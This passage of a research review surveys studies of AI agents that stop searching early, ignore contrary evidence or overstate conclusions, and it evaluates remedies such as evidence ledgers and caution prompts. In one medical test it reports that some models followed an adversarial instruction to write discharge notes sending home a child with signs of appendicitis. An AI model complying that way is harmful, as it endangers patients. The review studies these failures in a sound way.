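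As with web search, some of the difference in accuracy reflects the difficulty of the cases. In the shop, GPT-5 diagnosed 87% of the easy faults and completed the evidence for 59% of them, compared with 45% and 29% for the hard faults. Easy faults often produce an explicit error message that both identifies the cause and counts as evidence.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the lists of necessary facts were too strict by reading 100 records in which GPT-5 or one of two other models gave the right diagnosis on incomplete evidence. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at an error message or event that pointed to the fault, without tracing it to its source. In 22, the agent had guessed from ambiguous evidence. In the other five, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the annotators had missed.

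In one of the paper's examples, an agent stopped at a symptom. The slower responses from the shop's product catalogue went from taking about 2 milliseconds to about 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed a deliberate delay in the program's code without opening the code, which contained an instruction to wait for three seconds. A shortage of computing power or a slow network could also have caused the slowdown.

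The test makes such guesses easier because the agents only had to choose one component and one fault type from a list. An error message may be enough to make that choice, so an agent gains little by tracing the fault further. But an engineer who has to repair the system needs to know which line or setting to change. Whether the agent stopped too early therefore depends on what the diagnosis is for, as it does when a doctor must choose a treatment as well as name a disease.

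### Scientific agents

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates of ignored evidence. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks have a fairly clear procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example by adding chemicals to a solution to identify the metals in it.

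The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in a sample of the records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments and to mark how they were connected, then searched the results for particular patterns. In 68% of these records, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In 26%, it revised a belief because of contrary evidence, and in 71% it never updated any belief. Only 7% contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

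The 68% covers any unused result, including results that support the agent's hypothesis or have no bearing on it, so it is not comparable with the 10% of runs in which Ko's agent overlooked a refutation. A scientific agent also usually receives test results directly, so it has fewer chances to miss evidence by failing to find or open a document.

Some results can safely go unused, such as a program's report that it has converted a file. This may be why unused results were most common (82%) in tasks with a clear procedure and least common (60%) in those that required hypotheses. The difference suggests that agents adapted somewhat to the task, although Ríos-García and colleagues argue that agents reason in the same way whatever the task demands. Even 60% is high for tasks that depend on using evidence.

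The figures on revising beliefs have a similar problem. An agent whose first hypothesis is right may never find evidence against it, so it may have no reason to revise. Revising in 26% of all records would be impressive if only 30% contained a refutation, but poor if 90% did. Ríos-García and colleagues also judge the agents against an ideal of scientific reasoning rather than against scientists doing the same tasks, who would probably leave some results unused too.

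One of their experiments bears more directly on early commitment. They started agents partway through the record of an earlier successful run. In tasks with a clear procedure, one or two good steps were enough to improve the success rate. In harder tasks, such as identifying metals in a solution, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole record. If a bad first idea had been the main problem, a good start should have helped more. But the first steps of a successful run may have contained only routine measurements, which would not have helped the agent find the right idea.

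Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the underlying model causes these failures and that improving the program around it will not fix them. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of program for 1.5%. But they compared only two programs, which differ mainly in how the agent writes its tool calls.

Wang and colleagues found larger differences when they ran one model, GLM-5.1, in five programs. In the ticket service, it gathered complete evidence for 38% of faults in a ReAct loop and 81% in Codex, a program for coding agents. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 67%, and it used about 60% more text per case. At least in fault diagnosis, then, how thoroughly an agent investigates depends on the program as well as the model. The smaller gain in accuracy suggests that many of the extra checks confirmed answers the agent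 would have given anyway.

Most of the models in these studies are from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may fail at different rates.

### How far to trust the labels

All of these findings except Cloud-OpsBench's depend on labels that a language model gave the records. Each team checked some labels against human judgements and found high agreement. For the scientific agents, people agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 95.7% of labels in 25 records, slightly more than they agreed with each other. For the cloud faults, two researchers reviewed 30 records and found the labels reliable.

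The check by Ko and colleagues is less reassuring. The annotators' majority verdict matched the evaluator's on all 30 questions, but to keep the work manageable, the researchers chose runs with fewer than six rounds of tool use, while the main agents averaged more than 40 turns. A model is more likely to lose track of evidence in a long record. The annotators also judged only whether the results supported the answer. They did not check the evaluator's judgment of what the agent believed, which determines whether a failure counts as a bare assertion or a premature exit. The total number of underverified answers is therefore more trustworthy than the breakdown into four types of failure.

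That reading depends on what the agent wrote, so if an agent considered a condition but did not mention it, the evaluator would record a premature exit. The evaluator could also miss the same problems as the agents, since some of them ran on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. It may accept weak evidence that an agent accepted, as it did with the wedding in the rabbi case. The true rate of underverified answers would then be higher than reported.

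Human agreement on the labels would not show that they identify mistakes, because two people can agree that an agent never used a result and still disagree about whether it should have. A better test would be to restart the agent just before it answered, make it run the missing check, and see how often its answer changed. If it rarely changed, most of the missing checks were unnecessary. The saved incidents in Cloud-OpsBench would suit this test because the missing facts are known and the tools always return the same results.

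Even without such a comparison, the records show that agents often answer before using all their turns or checking every condition, and that these answers are less reliable than fully checked ones. A user could reasonably treat an unchecked condition as a warning sign without knowing whether incomplete checking causes the errors.

### Searching too much

Agents also waste searches, sometimes in the same runs in which they stop too early. By definition, stagnation and premature exit both require a condition with no evidence either way, so they can occur only in underverified answers. With gpt-oss-120b, 76% of answers were underverified, 56% of runs stagnated and 60% ended in a premature exit, so at least 40% of runs had both problems. In those runs, the agent spent its last turns on searches that achieved nothing while it had yet to address another condition.

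Stagnation is not always a mistake. An agent has to try a search to learn that it is unproductive, and stopping after three failures may be sensible. But many of the searches seem to have been unnecessary. With a running ledger of the evidence, Tongyi DeepResearch took 17 turns on average instead of 48 and was slightly more accurate.

In fault diagnosis, the smallest models wasted the most effort. Qwen3-8B took 16 steps per case in the online shop, nearly three times as many as GPT-5, but 45% of its tool calls were exact repeats of earlier ones, and it gathered complete evidence for only 19% of faults. Wang and colleagues also describe agents that kept investigating after they had found the cause. Some had already seen that a service was set to run zero copies, which fully explained why it was down.

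Other agents collected everything they needed and still got the answer wrong. Qwen3-14B did this in 22% of cases in the shop and 18% in the ticket service, compared with 4% and 2% for GPT-5. These failures resemble those of the students in Munich who opened every important finding and still misdiagnosed the patient. Forcing Qwen3-14B to search longer would be unlikely to help in those cases, but GPT-5 might benefit from a rule that made it finish its checks.

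## Tests that remove the evidence for an answer

Search records can show that an agent left a condition unchecked, but not whether the evidence it collected influenced its answer. One test is to remove that evidence and run the agent again. If an agent relies on a crash test to blame an air bag failure on a bad connector, it should be less willing to give that answer when the crash test is missing from the file. An agent that gives the same answer just as firmly may have other evidence, remember the answer from training, or answer regardless of the evidence it is given.

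The first two reasons can be legitimate, so a removal test has to separate them from the third. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) notes that withdrawing evidence may remove one justification for an answer and leave another intact, in which case the model should keep the answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) shows how much researchers have to hide when an agent can search freely. For each question, its filter hides about 30 passages taken from the source articles, plus any other passage that contains the answer, so an agent that still answers correctly must be relying on memory.

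### Medical questions with the right answer deleted

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct answer instead of the evidence for it. They took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools, and deleted the correct option from half of them. They mixed these with the intact questions and told the models they could abstain if no option was appropriate.

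The researchers also gave the models 861 health questions from HealthBench and 191 requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe advice. The table shows how often each model answered when, by the researchers' standard, it should have held back.

| Model | MedQA, right option deleted | AfriMed-QA, right option deleted | HealthBench | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 68% | 21% | 74% |
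| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 82% | 25% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 73% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 53% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 74% | 45% | 91% |

All five models now have successors. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered every one of these rates but left most of them high.

Handler and colleagues call all of this premature closure, but they measured answering without enough information rather than stopping a search, since the models had nothing to search. The models could have responded to the open-ended questions by asking for more details, but the researchers scored only a single response.

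Choosing the best remaining option is not always a mistake. "Which of these is the most likely diagnosis?" has an answer even if the true diagnosis is not on the list, and the second-best treatment may be a sensible choice when the best one is unavailable. Exam questions also nearly always have a right answer, so if none of the options looks convincing, that is some evidence that the model has missed something. These models were given no warning that half of the questions were broken.

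This defence is weaker when the instructions warn that there may be no valid option and penalise wrong choices. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) found that models given such instructions still chose an invalid option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. They sometimes did so even on questions they reliably got right in their original form, so they presumably knew the missing answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted answers and told models that they could choose none. The rate of invalid choices ranged from 12% to 97.5% across eleven models, and it changed when the same choice was presented differently.

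On HealthBench questions that lacked important details, the models answered too readily in an average of 81% of cases when the question did not sound dangerous and 19% when it might have been urgent. Another 250 questions contained enough information to answer, so answering them directly did not count as premature, which lowers the overall rates.

The 81% probably overstates the problem, because the label applied whenever a model answered a low-risk question directly without seeking clarification. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with little context. Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave some interim advice, and recommended follow-up care. It might have done better to ask about medication first, but listing many possible causes is nearly the opposite of settling on one. The baseline prompt had also asked for a "clear, direct" response.

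The adversarial requests test a failure less closely related to premature closure. One prompt described a five-year-old with three days of pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and other classic signs of appendicitis, and included an instruction to write notes sending the child home with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Some responses named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis and still documented the discharge. The models that complied failed by following an unsafe instruction, not by lacking information or stopping their reasoning too early.

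Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rates on the altered exam questions and the lowest on the adversarial requests, so a model's result on one of these tests is weak evidence of how it will do on the others.

### Investigations that may end without a cause

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) uses a test that is closer to a real search. Agents investigate accidents, vehicle defects and server faults using files based mostly on official reports. An agent starts with a short brief, a few items of evidence, and an index that lists the rest by neutral titles only. The median file has 115 items. In each of up to 15 turns, the agent updates its notes and can request up to 12 more items. Its final answer must begin by declaring the case closed or not closed.

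An agent that leaves a case open reports what is established, what is missing, and its provisional assessment. It therefore doesn't have to choose between overclaiming and saying nothing, whereas a model taking an exam has almost no other options.

The main test has 64 cases. The official investigators determined the cause in 23 and left it undetermined in 41. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash closed all 23 determined cases and also 17 of the 41 undetermined ones. It named the right cause in 84% of cases, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which judged the answers, rated 91% of them as overstated, meaning that they presented as established something the evidence only suggested.

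In one of the undetermined cases, a small plane failed to climb on two attempts, took off on a third, reached about 20 feet and hit trees. A test after the accident found low compression in one cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, treated the weak cylinder as proof of a serious engine defect and closed the case. Gemini also closed the case, although it attributed the accident to reduced engine power and wrote that the mechanical reason could not be determined.

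Qwen's mistakes were more serious than Gemini's. Qwen misjudged the evidence, while Gemini described it fairly well but still closed the case. Under the researchers' rule, a case stays open if the report establishes an event but not its cause. Gemini may have treated the loss of power as a sufficient cause, so some of its 17 wrong closures could reflect a different standard for how far back an explanation has to go. The same question arose with the cloud faults, where an error message could be enough to name the fault but not to repair it.

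The overstatement rate depends heavily on the judge. GPT-6 Sol found overstatement in 91% of Gemini's answers and 97% of Qwen's, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 55% and 81%. GPT-6 Sol judged that 9% of Gemini's answers named the right cause without overstating it, and Claude judged that 42% did. On a sample of 50 answers from other agents, the two judges agreed about overstatement only half the time, little better than chance (κ = 0.15). A third judge, Grok 4.7, mostly agreed with GPT-6 Sol. It seems safe to say that Gemini often overstated its conclusions, but the 91% rate is less certain.

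### A rule that reads no evidence

Counting correct closures is also less informative than it looks, because the source of a report largely predicts whether it determined a cause. The four transport and chemical safety boards in the data usually determined one, but the US aviation accident reports and vehicle defect investigations usually did not.

Bi and colleagues therefore tried a rule that closes every case from the boards and leaves every other case open. It handles 18 of the 23 determined cases correctly and 36 of the 41 undetermined ones. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of those two rates:

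½ (18/23 + 36/41) ≈ 83.0%

The average prevents an agent from scoring well by always or never closing. Gemini scored 79.3% and GPT-6 Sol 81.8%, so neither beat a rule that uses none of the evidence.

The models still seem to have used the evidence. When the researchers calculated balanced accuracy within each source and averaged the results, Gemini scored 77% and GPT-6 Sol 73%, while the rule scored exactly 50% because it gives every case from a source the same answer. These figures are rough, since the aviation and vehicle sources had only two or three determined cases each and the boards had only five undetermined ones. An agent could also use the source as a clue without being told to, much as a doctor who knows that most patients at a clinic have nothing serious might send one home on less evidence.

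### Removing the grounds for a conclusion

The removal test avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same case. For each of the 23 determined cases, Bi and colleagues identified the *grounds*, the items of evidence that the conclusion rests on. They removed the grounds from one version of the file and the same number of other items from a control version. The removed items no longer appeared in the index.

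The control is needed because an agent might leave a case open only because the file looks sparse. Both versions are equally sparse and come from the same source, so a difference in how often agents close the case should come from the evidence for an answer. The table shows how often each model closed the case.

| Model | Full file | Control | Grounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 93% | 87% |
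| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 87% | 83% | 35% |

Gemini and Qwen closed nearly as many cases when the evidence for an answer was removed as when it was present. GPT-6 Sol closed 19 of the 23 control cases, but only eight after the evidence was removed. Versions of Qwen that the researchers had trained for the task also responded more to the removal than the original Qwen did.

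In one case about faulty side air bags, the file contained 5,235 warranty claims for replacement parts, a record of a campaign to repair defective connectors, and crash tests with the side air bags disabled. The official finding was that faulty connectors could deactivate the air bag. Without the repair record and the crash tests, Qwen closed the case on the warranty claims alone. Thousands of replacements suggest that something was wrong with the part, but they don't show what the fault was or how it affected the air bag.

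GPT-6 Sol had an advantage in this test. The researchers defined the grounds as the items GPT-6 Sol had cited in an earlier answer, which it wrote after seeing the official analysis. The test therefore removed the evidence that GPT-6 Sol tends to rely on. Gemini may have based its conclusions on other items still in the file, and in some cases those items may have been sufficient.

The researchers checked whether the removed information might appear elsewhere in the file, and found no sign of it in only 10 of the 23 cases. In those 10, Gemini closed the case 93% of the time without the grounds and every time in the controls, while GPT-6 Sol did so 40% of the time without the grounds and 90% in the controls. Repeated information is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the check would not detect independent evidence for the same conclusion. Gemini may also have recognised some accidents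 from its training, although the files hid names, dates and places. A fairer comparison would remove the items that each model itself cited.

Even then, the test would measure only the closure decision, the choice between stating a conclusion and leaving the case open. It would not show whether an agent had searched enough, because no amount of searching can recover an item that is no longer in the file. GPT-6 Sol judged that Gemini had named specific missing evidence in each of the 24 undetermined cases it left open, so Gemini's weakness seems to be in deciding when a gap is serious enough to prevent a conclusion.

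Exam questions would not have revealed this weakness. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely model to answer a question after its correct answer had been deleted.

### Scientific agents that keep their answers

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data with the evidence removed, so that it no longer supported any answer, and another with the evidence reversed, so that it supported a different answer. They confirmed each change with a statistical check. The agents, which included three Claude models, two GPT-5.6 models and an agent called Biomni, wrote and ran code to analyse the data files.

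One question is which of four genes researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". All 16 runs with the gene deleted chose PECAM1. When Zhang and Li instead swapped its values with those of another option, PAX7, only five of the 16 runs switched to PAX7.

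Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data. With the evidence removed, they still earned 77% of the available credit. In 35% of these runs they said the question could not be answered from the data, but in 84% of those they gave the original answer anyway. When the data supported a different answer, they gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the original in 30%. They reported that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original, so they had usually noticed that something did not fit.

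The agents failed to heed the evidence in these cases, but many of their answers were reasonable. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and deleting it from a file doesn't change that. The agents answered 83% of the questions correctly without any data. A scientist who knew that much might well suspect an error in the file before doubting the biology.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found that a gene typical of rod cells in the eye was most active in cone cells in the data. It concluded that the column was probably mislabelled and answered from known biology. Its suspicion was correct, because the researchers had moved the values from rods to cones, but Zhang and Li count this as overruling the data.

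The answer format also explains much of the result for missing evidence, because the original questions had no option for insufficient data. When the researchers added one, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with the evidence removed and never with the original data, and the credit they earned without the evidence fell from 77% to 31%. The option made little difference when the evidence was reversed, which is appropriate because the reversed data still supported an answer.

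To see how much background knowledge mattered, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Without data, the Claude agents then got 27% of the questions right, about what guessing would give, but with data they still got 91% right. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, compared with 58% when they could see the names. The agents could evidently read the data, but had been giving more weight to what they already knew.

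Hiding the names helped less when the evidence was missing, and the agents still earned 52% of the credit. They often ruled out three of the four genes and chose the fourth. This is sound reasoning if one of the four must be right, but it would be risky in an open search, where the agent may never have considered the right answer, as happened with Feldman in the rabbi case.

### When a missing fact counts as evidence

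A missing name is strong evidence only if the source should be complete, like a full staff list. Two benchmarks test whether models can tell complete sources from partial ones, and their results differ.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Absence Is Evidence* that models were too quick to answer "no". One of their questions asks whether a fictional conference published a paper with a certain phrase in its title. The model sees three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one version, the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the answer is no. In the other, they come from a "highlights digest", so the answer is unknown.

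With basic instructions, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B were right at least 86% of the time when the name of the source implied a complete list, but at most 25% of the time when it implied a partial one. Gemma answered "no" every time the name implied a partial list. When the text stated whether the list was complete, and the instructions explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models got both versions right in at least 95% of pairs. Their main difficulty was inferring how much a source covered from the kind of source it was, which agents usually have to do on the web.

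*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) found mostly the opposite mistake. In one case, a service has passed its tests and may go live if it also has approval, but the record doesn't mention approval. The prompt states which kinds of fact the record covers completely. If the list of permitted services is complete, the correct answer to whether this one may go live is "no"; otherwise it is "unknown".

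When the record was complete for only some kinds of fact, including the kind being asked about, five of the six models correctly answered "no" in 5% to 62% of cases. They often answered "unknown" instead. In a version that required a decision, the same five asked for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases they should have refused. The sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, made almost no mistakes in either version, which suggests the questions were clear enough to answer.

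The benchmarks tested different models, and one described sources in ordinary language while the other used formal rules, so either difference could explain the conflict. But models can also err in opposite directions on the same test. When Belardinelli and colleagues split the evidence between a complete source and a partial one, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly treated absence from the partial source as a "no" in 30% of cases, but failed to rely on the complete source in only 5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro never made the first mistake but made the second in 14% of cases. An instruction to be more cautious might therefore help Flash but make Pro worse.

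## Prompts, evidence ledgers and second reviewers for agents

The easiest remedies leave the model unchanged. A developer can add a sentence to its instructions, keep a table of evidence alongside its search record, or have several agents work on the same question. These resemble the warnings, structured reflection and second opinions that researchers have tried with doctors. Some one-sentence instructions worked much better on agents than warnings have worked on doctors, although they made one model worse. An evidence ledger raised three agents' accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. There is little evidence so far that second reviewers help, and they are expensive.

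### Telling an agent to look for contrary evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on six models in their wrong-guess experiment, where a user suggests the wrong author for an invented book. The first was to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The second was to open at least one source supporting each candidate the agent had seen. The agent was still limited to eight calls.

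The table shows the percentage-point change from runs with the same wrong guess but no added instruction. "Opened" refers to runs where the agent opened a document supporting the right answer.

| Model | Search against: opened | Search against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
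| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The first three models had lost accuracy mainly because they did not retrieve or open the contrary evidence. When told to search for it, they opened it more often, and their accuracy rose by about the same amount. Sol regained nearly all of the 42 points it had lost because of the wrong guess.

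The second instruction helped these models less, perhaps because of its wording. An agent that has searched only for the user's candidate has seen only one name, so it can obey the instruction without looking for anyone else. The agent in the rabbi case could have obeyed it after searching only for Fuchs.

GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more contrary evidence, so the instruction must have changed how the model used the evidence. The gain was larger than the 21 points it had lost because of the wrong guess, which suggests that the instruction also fixed some errors unrelated to the guess.

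MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary evidence but became less accurate, possibly because the first instruction also applies to correct hypotheses. An agent that has already found the right author must still look for evidence against that person, and three of the six relevant documents contain such evidence. A model that weighs sources poorly could then abandon the right answer. The wrong guess had not made Sonnet 4.6 less accurate, and neither instruction made much difference to that model.

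Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory. Every run began with a wrong guess, so the results don't show what the instructions would do after a right guess, where a search for contrary evidence could do more harm.

Similar warnings mostly failed with doctors, but the doctors often had all the evidence already or did not know about the disease they missed. These agents were missing a document that an ordinary search would return, so telling them to search helped. The instruction also stays in an agent's context at every turn, whereas the Canadian medical students had to remember a seminar from more than three weeks earlier.

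### Two techniques from psychology

A model has less to work out when its instructions are more specific. Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models two techniques that psychologists had developed for people doing Wason's number task.

In *Think-in-Opposites*, the model picks one property of the last set of numbers it tested and builds a new set with the opposite property. After testing 8, 10, 12, for example, it might pick the rising order and try 12, 10, 8. The falling set would expose a mistake that another rising set could not.

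*Dual-Goal* asks the model to find and state two rules, one for "DAX" sets, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" sets, which don't. The feedback on its tests is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". A set that breaks the hidden rule is now an example of the second rule, which gives the model a reason to look for such sets.

For the six models that ran in thinking mode, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56% across the two techniques (55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal). The five models that ran without it went from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. Under Dual-Goal, Qwen3-32B without thinking dropped from 33% to 10%, and all its successes were first guesses, made before it had tested anything. Keeping track of two rules may be too hard for a model that writes only a few words per turn.

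The techniques also made the thinking models write more. In the five models with reported lengths, text per turn rose by an average of 17% with Think-in-Opposites and 38% with Dual-Goal. Longer reasoning might explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. Qwen3-14B improved from 34% to 58% with Dual-Goal while writing only 1% more, and QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% with Think-in-Opposites while writing less.

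Jhaveri and colleagues also tried Think-in-Opposites on a task where the model works out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. Average success rose from 52% to 62% with thinking enabled but did not change without it. They could not use Dual-Goal there because a hypothesis about a particular set of objects has no clear opposite.

"Stephen Fuchs" has no clear opposite either, so neither technique transfers directly to web search. A rough equivalent would be to change one part of the last query, such as removing the candidate's name but keeping the conditions. In the rabbi case, that would have produced a query that named both congregations but no rabbi, like the one that found Feldman. These experiments did not test such a rule, but it would be easy to try.

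### Encouraging models to withhold an answer

The safety prompt in the study by Handler and colleagues addresses the decision to settle on an answer rather than the search for one. For exam questions, it instructed models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and added, "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess."

On questions with the correct option deleted, the average answer rate fell from about 70% to 48% in both exam sets. Grok 3's rate fell most, from 75% to 29% on the US questions, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. For the other four models, the answer rate on the altered questions fell by about 18 points, while accuracy on the intact ones fell by an average of only one point.

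Radiologists who merely become more cautious report fewer real abnormalities as well as fewer false ones. These four models lost few correct answers, so they must have had some ability, unused under the ordinary prompt, to recognise the altered questions.

Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how many questions have no valid answer. In the experiment, half did. If a false answer and a lost right answer are equally bad, the prompt helps these four models on balance when more than about 5% of questions are unanswerable:

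17.6p > 1.0(1 − p)

Here p is the proportion of unanswerable questions. In medicine, a false answer is often worse than no answer, which would lower the threshold.

The effects on open-ended questions were smaller. A version of the prompt told models to express uncertainty and recommend urgent care when needed. It reduced inappropriate answers by 4 to 8 points on the HealthBench questions and 9 to 20 points on the adversarial requests, but every model still answered more than half of the adversarial requests inappropriately. In the appendicitis case, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with sending the child home under both prompts.

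The prompt did not make the models needlessly cautious on HealthBench questions that contained enough information. With either prompt, the models asked for clarification or urged further care in about 3.5% of those cases.

In the hand tremor case, the safety prompt raised Grok 3's score from 0.08 to 0.75. Grok 3 mentioned causes briefly instead of listing them in detail, advised the patient to see a healthcare provider, and explained when to seek emergency care. This was probably safer advice, but the score improved because Grok 3 committed to less, and there is no sign that it considered more alternatives. A prompt like this can stop an agent from overclaiming, but the agent still has to find the evidence it missed.

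### A running ledger of evidence

An evidence ledger is meant to show what evidence is missing while the search is still under way. In the live ledger of Ko and colleagues, a separate step after every turn uses the latest results to mark each condition in the question as satisfied, refuted or unknown for each candidate. The agent sees the updated ledger before it chooses its next action. Structured reflection is the closest medical equivalent, although doctors usually do it after they have collected the findings.

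The researchers also tested a simpler remedy, similar to a diagnostic pause. When the agent tried to answer, the program blocked the answer and added an instruction to check whether it had verified every condition, and the agent went on searching. The program could block an answer up to three times.

| Agent | Correct | Underverified | Turns | Candidates per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% | 48 | 0.27 |
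| Tongyi DeepResearch with ledger | 58.9% | 51.4% | 17 | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% | 41 | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b with ledger | 41.4% | 57.7% | 37 | 0.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% | 44 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b with extra turns | 41.3% | 52.9% | 71 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-120b with ledger | 50.7% | 49.8% | 42 | 0.29 |

With gpt-oss-120b, extra turns reduced underverified answers almost as much as the ledger did but hardly improved accuracy. They raised the share of answers that were both right and fully verified from 17% to 32%, mostly because the agent found support for answers that would have been right anyway. The ledger also raised this share to 32%, and it reduced wrong answers from 61% to 49%.

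The last column of the table helps explain the difference. If the extra turns had introduced no new candidates, the rate would have fallen from 0.24 to about 0.15 because there were more turns. It fell to 0.10, so the agent probably spent nearly all its extra turns on candidates it already had, and telling an agent to check again does not help much if it rechecks the same candidates.

In Tongyi DeepResearch, by contrast, the ledger's main benefit was a shorter search. The agent considered more candidates per turn but took so many fewer turns that it probably considered fewer overall, roughly seven instead of 13. Its rate of underverified answers barely changed, and the share of runs in which it claimed without evidence that a condition was met rose from 20% to 28%.

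In gpt-oss-120b, the largest improvement was in premature exits, where the agent never addresses a condition. These fell from 60% of runs to about a third. A ledger would be expected to help most with premature exits, because an entry marked "unknown" gives the agent something specific to search for.

The number of turns understates how much computation the ledger adds, because each turn also needs a model call to update it. An agent that takes 42 turns with the ledger therefore makes about 84 calls, compared with 71 for the agent that had to keep searching. The updates probably read less text than the main calls, so the total computation could be similar. Tongyi DeepResearch still makes fewer calls with the ledger, about 34 instead of 48, and half of those 34 go to a smaller model.

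The averages over 215 questions are much better evidence for the ledger than the rabbi example. In the printed log, the first ledger entry comes after the search that found Feldman, so we can't tell from the log whether the ledger prompted that search. The agents also sampled their text with some randomness, so another run without a ledger might have tried the same query.

### Who fills in the ledger

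Bi and colleagues found that a ledger helped very little. They told Qwen3.5-9B to keep notes and a list of its hypotheses while it investigated accidents and faults. The model still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers, compared with 97% without the list. It closed 93% of the cases with a known cause, up from 81%, but left open only 18% of the undetermined ones, about the same as without the list.

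One difference is that Qwen filled in its own ledger as part of the investigation, while the web-search study used a separate step to judge the results. Any misjudgment by Qwen could therefore go straight into the ledger. If it took one weak cylinder as proof of an engine defect, it could record the defect as well supported. For the two gpt-oss agents in the web-search study, the agent's own model carried out the separate step, so a ledger can help without a second model. But it may matter that this step looks at the latest results without having to plan the next search.

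The contents of the ledgers also differ. A web question comes with conditions that an answer must meet, but an accident file does not, so the model must decide what would be enough to establish a cause. A ledger can rank the hypotheses without showing whether the evidence for the top one is good enough.

Finally, the models differ in ability. The ledger raised accuracy by 5 points in gpt-oss-20b and by 12 in gpt-oss-120b. This resembles the medical finding that structured reflection helped residents but not students. Tongyi DeepResearch gained least despite being the most accurate, perhaps because it had already been trained to search differently.

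These differences occur together, so the two studies can't show which difference matters. A useful experiment would give Qwen a ledger filled in by a stronger model, then one that Qwen had filled in during a separate step. If only the first helped, the problem would be Qwen's judgment of the evidence. If both helped, having Qwen fill in the ledger in a separate step would be enough.

### Notes and stopping rules

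A long search record can also make an agent lose track of what it has found. Kausik and colleagues used a separate model call after each search to update a short summary of the established facts and open questions, and gave the agent this summary instead of the earlier results.

They first erased the agents' memories after every step to see how much the record mattered. Without its memory, a ReAct agent's accuracy on questions that require combining several facts fell from 30% to 12%. With the notes, its accuracy was 37%. Across four agent designs and three kinds of question, notes in ordinary prose outperformed the original memory in 10 of 12 comparisons.

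Prose notes also did better than notes in a fixed data format in nearly all of those comparisons. With the fixed format, the model often filled the space for open questions with statements such as "no evidence", which may have made answerable questions look unanswerable. The live ledger also has a fixed structure but still worked, so such structure is not always harmful. All the agents here used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and newer models may handle such formats better.

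Notes are risky if they leave out a detail that would later have counted against the answer. The agent can't reconsider evidence it no longer has, and there may be no sign that anything is missing.

Kausik and colleagues also compared their programmed stopping rule, which detects repetitive queries and results, with asking the model whether its search had stalled. They tested both on one agent that answered questions about computer code. With the programmed rule, the agent processed 39% less text and its accuracy rose by 16 points. When the researchers asked the model to judge conservatively, the agent processed 159% more text and its accuracy fell by 3 points. With a neutral prompt, it processed 56% less text, but its accuracy fell by 5 points.

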